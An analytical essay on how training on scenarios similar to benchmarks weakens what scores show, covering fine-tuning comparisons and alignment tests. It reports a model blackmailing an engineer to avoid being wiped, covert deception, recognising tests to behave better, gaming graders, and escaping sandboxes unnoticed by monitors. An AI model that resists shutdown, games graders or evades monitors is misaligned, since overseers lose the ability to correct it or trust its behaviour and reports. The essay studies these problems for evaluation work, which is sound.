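Suppose two models take a test of terminal work, and enough practice on similar tasks would raise either model's score by 20 points. Model A's developer has given it a lot of this practice, and Model B's developer has given it very little. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Score with no practice | Gain from developer's practice | Reported score | Score after equal fine-tuning |
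|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54% | 18 points | 72% | 54 + 20 = 74% |
| Model B | 60% | 4 points | 64% | 60 + 20 = 80% |

A reader who has only the reported scores sees A ahead by 8 points. An evaluator who fine-tunes both models on the same large set of terminal tasks finds B ahead by 6. The evaluator does not need to know how much either model had already been trained on such tasks, because A was already close to the limit of what that training could add, while B still had room to improve.

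The reversal depends on the assumption that practice has the same limit for both models. If A could gain 30 points from practice and B only 20, A would finish at 84% and stay ahead. The fine-tuning must also be long enough to bring both models close to their limits, or some of A's head start will remain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such changes of rank among the 56 models they tested. Equal fine-tuning moved a model by 4.8 places on average in the MMLU ranking, and by 16 places at most.

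### Trained ability and general ability

These experiments support a distinction between trained ability, which is skill at the kind of task a model practised, and general ability, which also helps with other kinds of task. A high score after training can be strong evidence of trained ability. The Qwen2.5 model that scored 86.5 in WebShop was good at finding products there, including ones it had never had to find before. The same score was weak evidence about its ability to do household chores, at which it had become slightly worse.

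A model's trained ability shouldn't be discounted because it came from practice, just as nobody discounts a surgeon's skill because it came from years of operations. If a company wants an agent for a terminal, and training on 1,700 practice tasks raises a model's success rate, that is a reason to choose the trained model.

The objection fails when people treat the score as a sign of broader ability. We often make that inference about people, because someone who masters one difficult job usually has abilities that help with others. Training can improve a model at one task without giving it such abilities, as when the larger Qwen2.5 model rose to 89 in BabyAI but fell to 10 in WebShop. Practising for tests can produce general ability if the tests are varied enough. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing pretraining documents by their similarity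 to benchmark questions, while keeping the test questions themselves out. This raised scores, and the results suggest that matching a diverse set of benchmarks builds broadly useful skills. However, a score on one test cannot show that a model has general ability.

Another objection is that equal fine-tuning removes a difference users care about, since most people use a model as its developer delivers it. In the invented example, someone who needs terminal work done today should choose Model A, even if Model B would be better after training it hasn't received. Similarly, if Opus 4.8 earned less in the vending business partly because Anthropic left out some business training, that omission made it less useful to a user who wanted a hard bargainer.

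Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues answer that people usually adapt base models before using them. This is a good answer for a company choosing a base model to train further, which would do better with Model B. It is weaker for finished assistants, because people do use those without further training. The researchers also tested 36 models with chat or instruction training, and equal fine-tuning largely closed the gap between old and new models there too.

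The complaint is also weaker when the practised skill has no use outside the test. Few users need a model to choose between four lettered options, so a lead on MMLU that comes from familiarity with that format is worth little to them. A lead on Terminal-Bench that comes from practice in terminals is worth much more, because the test resembles actual work. The reported score is the better guide for a buyer who needs exactly that work done, while the adjusted score is better for someone who wants to know whether newer models have improved in some way beyond preparation for the test.

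Ideally, evaluators would publish both. Fine-tuning all the models in the original experiment took about 10,000 hours on advanced chips, which is little compared with their initial training. Access is the greater obstacle, because outsiders cannot freely fine-tune a model whose weights are private. Applying the method to an environment such as Vending-Bench would also require many similar business simulations for training every competing model.

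## Alignment tests and training on similar scenarios

Alignment tests measure conduct, such as whether a model lies, cheats or resists control when it has the chance. A model can pass one without being trustworthy in general, whereas passing a skill test requires some ability to do the work. Training on scenarios similar to the test therefore weakens the evidence from an alignment test more than the evidence from a skill test. Practice in terminals at least makes a model good at working in them, but a model that has practised not blackmailing people may still falsify records.

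In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, researchers put models in fictional companies and closed off every harmless way of achieving their goals. In its well-known blackmail test, a model reads company email and learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. It can let the wipe go ahead or threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of later research.

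Suppose a newer model never blackmails Kyle. There are at least three possible explanations, which predict different results elsewhere:

| Why the rate is low | In similar scenes | In very different scenes | If the model believes the scene is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is disposed to behave well | Low | Low | Low |
| It learned how to respond to this kind of scene | Low | Possibly high | Low in similar scenes |
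| It recognises tests and behaves well in them | Low | Low wherever it suspects a test | Possibly high |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. The blackmail rate alone cannot show which ones are, so researchers also need tests that differ greatly from the training scenarios and some way to change or measure what the model believes about its situation.

### OpenAI's training against covert behaviour

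OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried this in 2025. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert people when it cannot comply. The Decoder reports that the training combined supervised and reinforcement learning and included examples meant to stop the models from refusing ordinary requests.

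The test consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, using other methods and covering other uses of AI. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction for each. Apollo built training environments and also led the evaluations, and the two teams shared all the data, so the separation depended on different researchers building the training and test environments. These environments still differed much more than training and test tasks within a single environment usually do. The result is good evidence that the models had not just learned how to respond to a few particular scenarios.

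The improvement is weaker evidence that the models would behave as well when they don't suspect a test. After the training, they reasoned more often about whether they were being evaluated. To check whether this affected their behavior, OpenAI edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they inserted such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

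A simple model gives an idea of how much. Assume that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Then:

measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate when it suspects nothing

Suppose, for illustration, that o3 recognised 20% of the tests before training. Its rate on the tests it did not recognise would then have been 16.25%, since 0.8 × 16.25% = 13%. Better recognition alone could lower the measured rate to 0.4% only if o3 recognised about 97.5% of the tests after training. If recognition rose only to 60%, the rate on unrecognised tests must have fallen to 1%. That would be a sixteenfold reduction, about half the measured one but still substantial.

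OpenAI also tested for deception in conversations representative of its real traffic, such as when a model claims to have fixed a user's code but has not. The rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this rate differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why this one was smaller. One possible reason is that these conversations were more realistic, so the models may have been less likely to suspect a test.

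The models would have learned to recognise tests even without this kind of training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning for capabilities, unrelated to scheming, also made them more aware of being evaluated. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of the research, notes that Anthropic saw the same steady rise while training Claude Opus 4.5.

### Training near Anthropic's blackmail test

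In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic generated tens of thousands of scenes with the same structure as the company's tests. In each, an AI has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on responses to these scenes and measured how often the copies misbehaved in three test scenes, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the model could not have read about the test.

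| Added training material | Amount, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenes in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenes in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

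Surprisingly, in the second row, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in scenes very similar to the test, removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. The examples worked much better when the AI explained its choice. To produce examples with explanations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instructions before training.

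Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenes resembling the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, which covers many other situations. The model trained on the advice conversations did best on an older version of that audit, even though in those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of using distant training material, because Claude also rewrote every answer in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training, so well-written answers may have mattered more than the choice of scene. The researchers also compared many sets of training material by their scores on the blackmail test and the two related ones. This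 is selection use, so the 1% rate probably understates misbehaviour somewhat for both kinds of material, and the separate audit is better evidence.

Released models show the same difference. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models it trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and that every model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that test. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have similar blackmail rates, near zero and 0% respectively, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

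Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 may also have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.8 system card that stated suspicion of being tested peaked with these two models. Training on thousands of artificial moral dilemmas could plausibly teach a model to recognise them. However, two models are weak evidence, and they have other things in common, including their generation.

Even Opus 4.5's result of zero covers only a few scenarios. A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog tested agents in other simulated workplaces and found four more kinds of failure. Agents altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript, and coached a person acting on their behalf.

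### What Opus 4.8 noticed about tests and graders

Anthropic tried to keep the alignment tests for Opus 4.8 separate from its training. None of the tests used the same tools, prompts or detailed scene designs as the training. The training could still have included broadly similar situations, and the model could still recognise a test by other signs.

Anthropic showed Opus 4.8 transcripts and had it rate how likely each was to be an artificial evaluation. The model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from 89 real work sessions by Anthropic's employees. It had more trouble with audits that continued a real coding session in a working sandbox. These were mostly genuine material, with a few invented turns at the end. In a similar check by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Opus 4.8 distinguished real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for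 Opus 4.7.

Anthropic calls this concerning because it had put unusual effort into making the audits realistic. It suspects that text written by language models contains subtle clues in its style and plot. However, the model was asked to look for signs of a test in these experiments, so they show how well it can recognise one, but not how often it does so unprompted or whether it then behaves differently.

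To study how awareness of being tested affects Opus 4.8's behaviour, Anthropic weakened patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with being tested, then repeated 200 audit scenes. Misbehaviour, including deception and the omission of important facts, increased moderately. Weakening arbitrary patterns, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misbehaviour, though less. All these changes made the model's output worse overall, which may account for some of the increase. The experiment suggests that awareness of testing makes Opus 4.8 look somewhat better than it is, but it does not suggest that the model behaves well mainly because it thinks it is being tested.

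Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. In about 0.1% of the attempts, Opus 4.8 had reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in a way that departed from the purpose of the task, sometimes when no one had mentioned a grader. In one case, the user wanted a lesson published on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking what to do, an early version of the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date.

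The written reasoning may reveal only part of this. Anthropic also used an experimental method that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, applying it to 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training attempts. In about 5% of them, Anthropic found signs of thinking about a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader appeared in 0.5%, a figure that includes tasks whose prompts did mention grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, and these rates are averages over training, so they may not hold for the finished model.

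This habit is a problem for a test of conduct even if the model means no harm, because a model that works out what a grader rewards will usually work out that an alignment grader rewards honesty. Anthropic reports that the habit did not lead to worse behaviour in its tests, and that it saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model. But a model that tries to please graders would also do well in tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which reviewed a draft of the assessment at Anthropic's request, made a similar point, that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 games its training. Anthropic agreed that it should ideally have better measurements.

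### Newer models and AISI's December figures

Later models in 2026 appear more sensitive to tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, an investigator with access to its internals found that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. If the model was more careful, the audit overstates its honesty, but if it played a role because it thought nothing was real, the audit could understate it.

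In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, which said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). Test recognition would produce this pattern, although a model might also read the line as a hint that someone disapproves of cheating. The result covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

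The same post compares near and distant tests. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's collection of tempting environments, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression is that outside such obvious traps it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Buyers who relied on the collection alone would therefore overestimate the model's honesty.

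Researchers often check for these problems by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results on covert behaviour depend on this. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening. Some are doing so faster than the institute had expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it. The Chinese news site Phoenix gives several of the figures in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026):

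- **Unwritten reasoning.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.
- **Escapes from a sandbox.** AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

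The 45% covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused in the other 64%, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%). AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. These figures show what the models can do when instructed, so they are not evidence that Mythos 5.2 would hide its reasoning or escape on its own initiative. But they weaken the argument, often made by evaluators, that a model had no suspicious thoughts if it didn't write any down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internals to run experiments like Anthropic's on Opus 4.8.

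### Keeping descriptions of tests out of training text

A model can also learn about tests by reading about them. The blackmail scene has been public since 2025, and a model trained on recent web text has probably read descriptions of it and explanations of what it measures. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests that developers remove information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods from the data before the initial training of potentially dangerous models. Cam, who works with the research group Geodesic, hopes that this would make it less useful for a model to reason about its own training and testing, and would preserve the ability to catch failures in the short term.

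The proposal responds to cases where models seemed to use such knowledge. Apollo Research found the Chinese model GLM-5.3 reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions in training might affect its later behaviour. Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular reinforcement learning method strengthens some behaviours. Cam is confident that filtering would help somewhat, but acknowledges that the case for it rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Geodesic has begun experiments.

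There is evidence that training on text about misconduct can change how a model behaves. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to get a high score. One set of documents increased reward hacking and another reduced it, even though the documents did not have to demonstrate it in a task. The effects often survived later training. Crude filtering is therefore risky, because removing every discussion of cheating on tests would also remove documents that discourage it.

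Filtering also makes a model less useful to people who build evaluations, because the model knows nothing about them. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), which proposed a much broader filter, responds to this objection by suggesting that developers train the model without the material, check it for safety, and only then teach a specialised copy about alignment research. That would work, but the copy would know about the tests, so later checks on it would be less reliable. Cam's narrower filter should have smaller drawbacks, since a model could still learn what deception is and why people worry about it, but the model might give the public poorer answers about how companies test AI.

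Filtering may also have limited benefit. Opus 4.8 apparently recognised simulated sessions by their style, which a model can pick up without reading about evaluations, and reinforcement learning increases test recognition by itself. A filter would miss some paraphrases, as word searches for benchmark questions do, and an agent with internet access could look up a test while taking it. Filtering seems most useful for keeping models from recognising particular published scenes. For those it has an advantage over secrecy, because researchers can keep publishing their tests for people to examine.

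### Repairing a fault and keeping the test

A developer that finds its model blackmails people has a strong reason to train against blackmail. Leaving the fault alone would give evaluators a cleaner test, but users would have a model with a known fault. Less dramatic behaviour can also do a lot of harm. The rate of deceptive replies in OpenAI's deception test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, which would mean about 17,000 fewer deceptive replies if users had 100,000 similar conversations. Those users would benefit whether or not the training made the covert-action tests harder to interpret.

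The argument against training on scenarios close to the test is that it may remove the symptom of a wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues describe such training as risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. For a narrow fault, such as a particular trick that gets a model to ignore its rules, they consider it sensible to train on exactly that trick. They regard blackmail as a sign of a broader failure, for which training on the test scenarios would be the wrong remedy. This seems right, though a developer often cannot tell at first which kind of fault it has found. Anthropic had several theories about the blackmail before it concluded that its safety training had contained too little practice with tools.

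Sometimes a developer can instead remove the cause of the bad behavior, as Anthropic did when it dropped the business training that had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty. The test remains valid because the developer doesn't train the model to behave well in it.

Developers usually hold some tests out by training the model on some families of scenes and never on others. They have to reserve whole families, because two blackmail scenes that differ only in names and companies are almost the same test. If misconduct falls as much in the reserved families as in the trained ones, the training probably changed something general about the model. OpenAI followed this logic when it used independently built environments, and Anthropic follows it by tracking results on tests unlike its training material.

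A model that produces no incidents in 300 independent runs of held-out tests could still have a true incident rate of about 1%, and repeating one scene 300 times reveals little about other scenes. Held-out tests also become less informative as developers use them to choose between models. A model that recognises tests in general will recognise held-out ones too, so evaluators also have to build scenes from real sessions or examine the model's internals.

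A test is still worth running after a developer has trained a model on it. If Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed Kyle after training on similar scenarios, that would be a very clear sign that something was wrong. But a pass has lost most of its value as evidence, so the developer needs a new test each time it fixes a fault by training on the old one.
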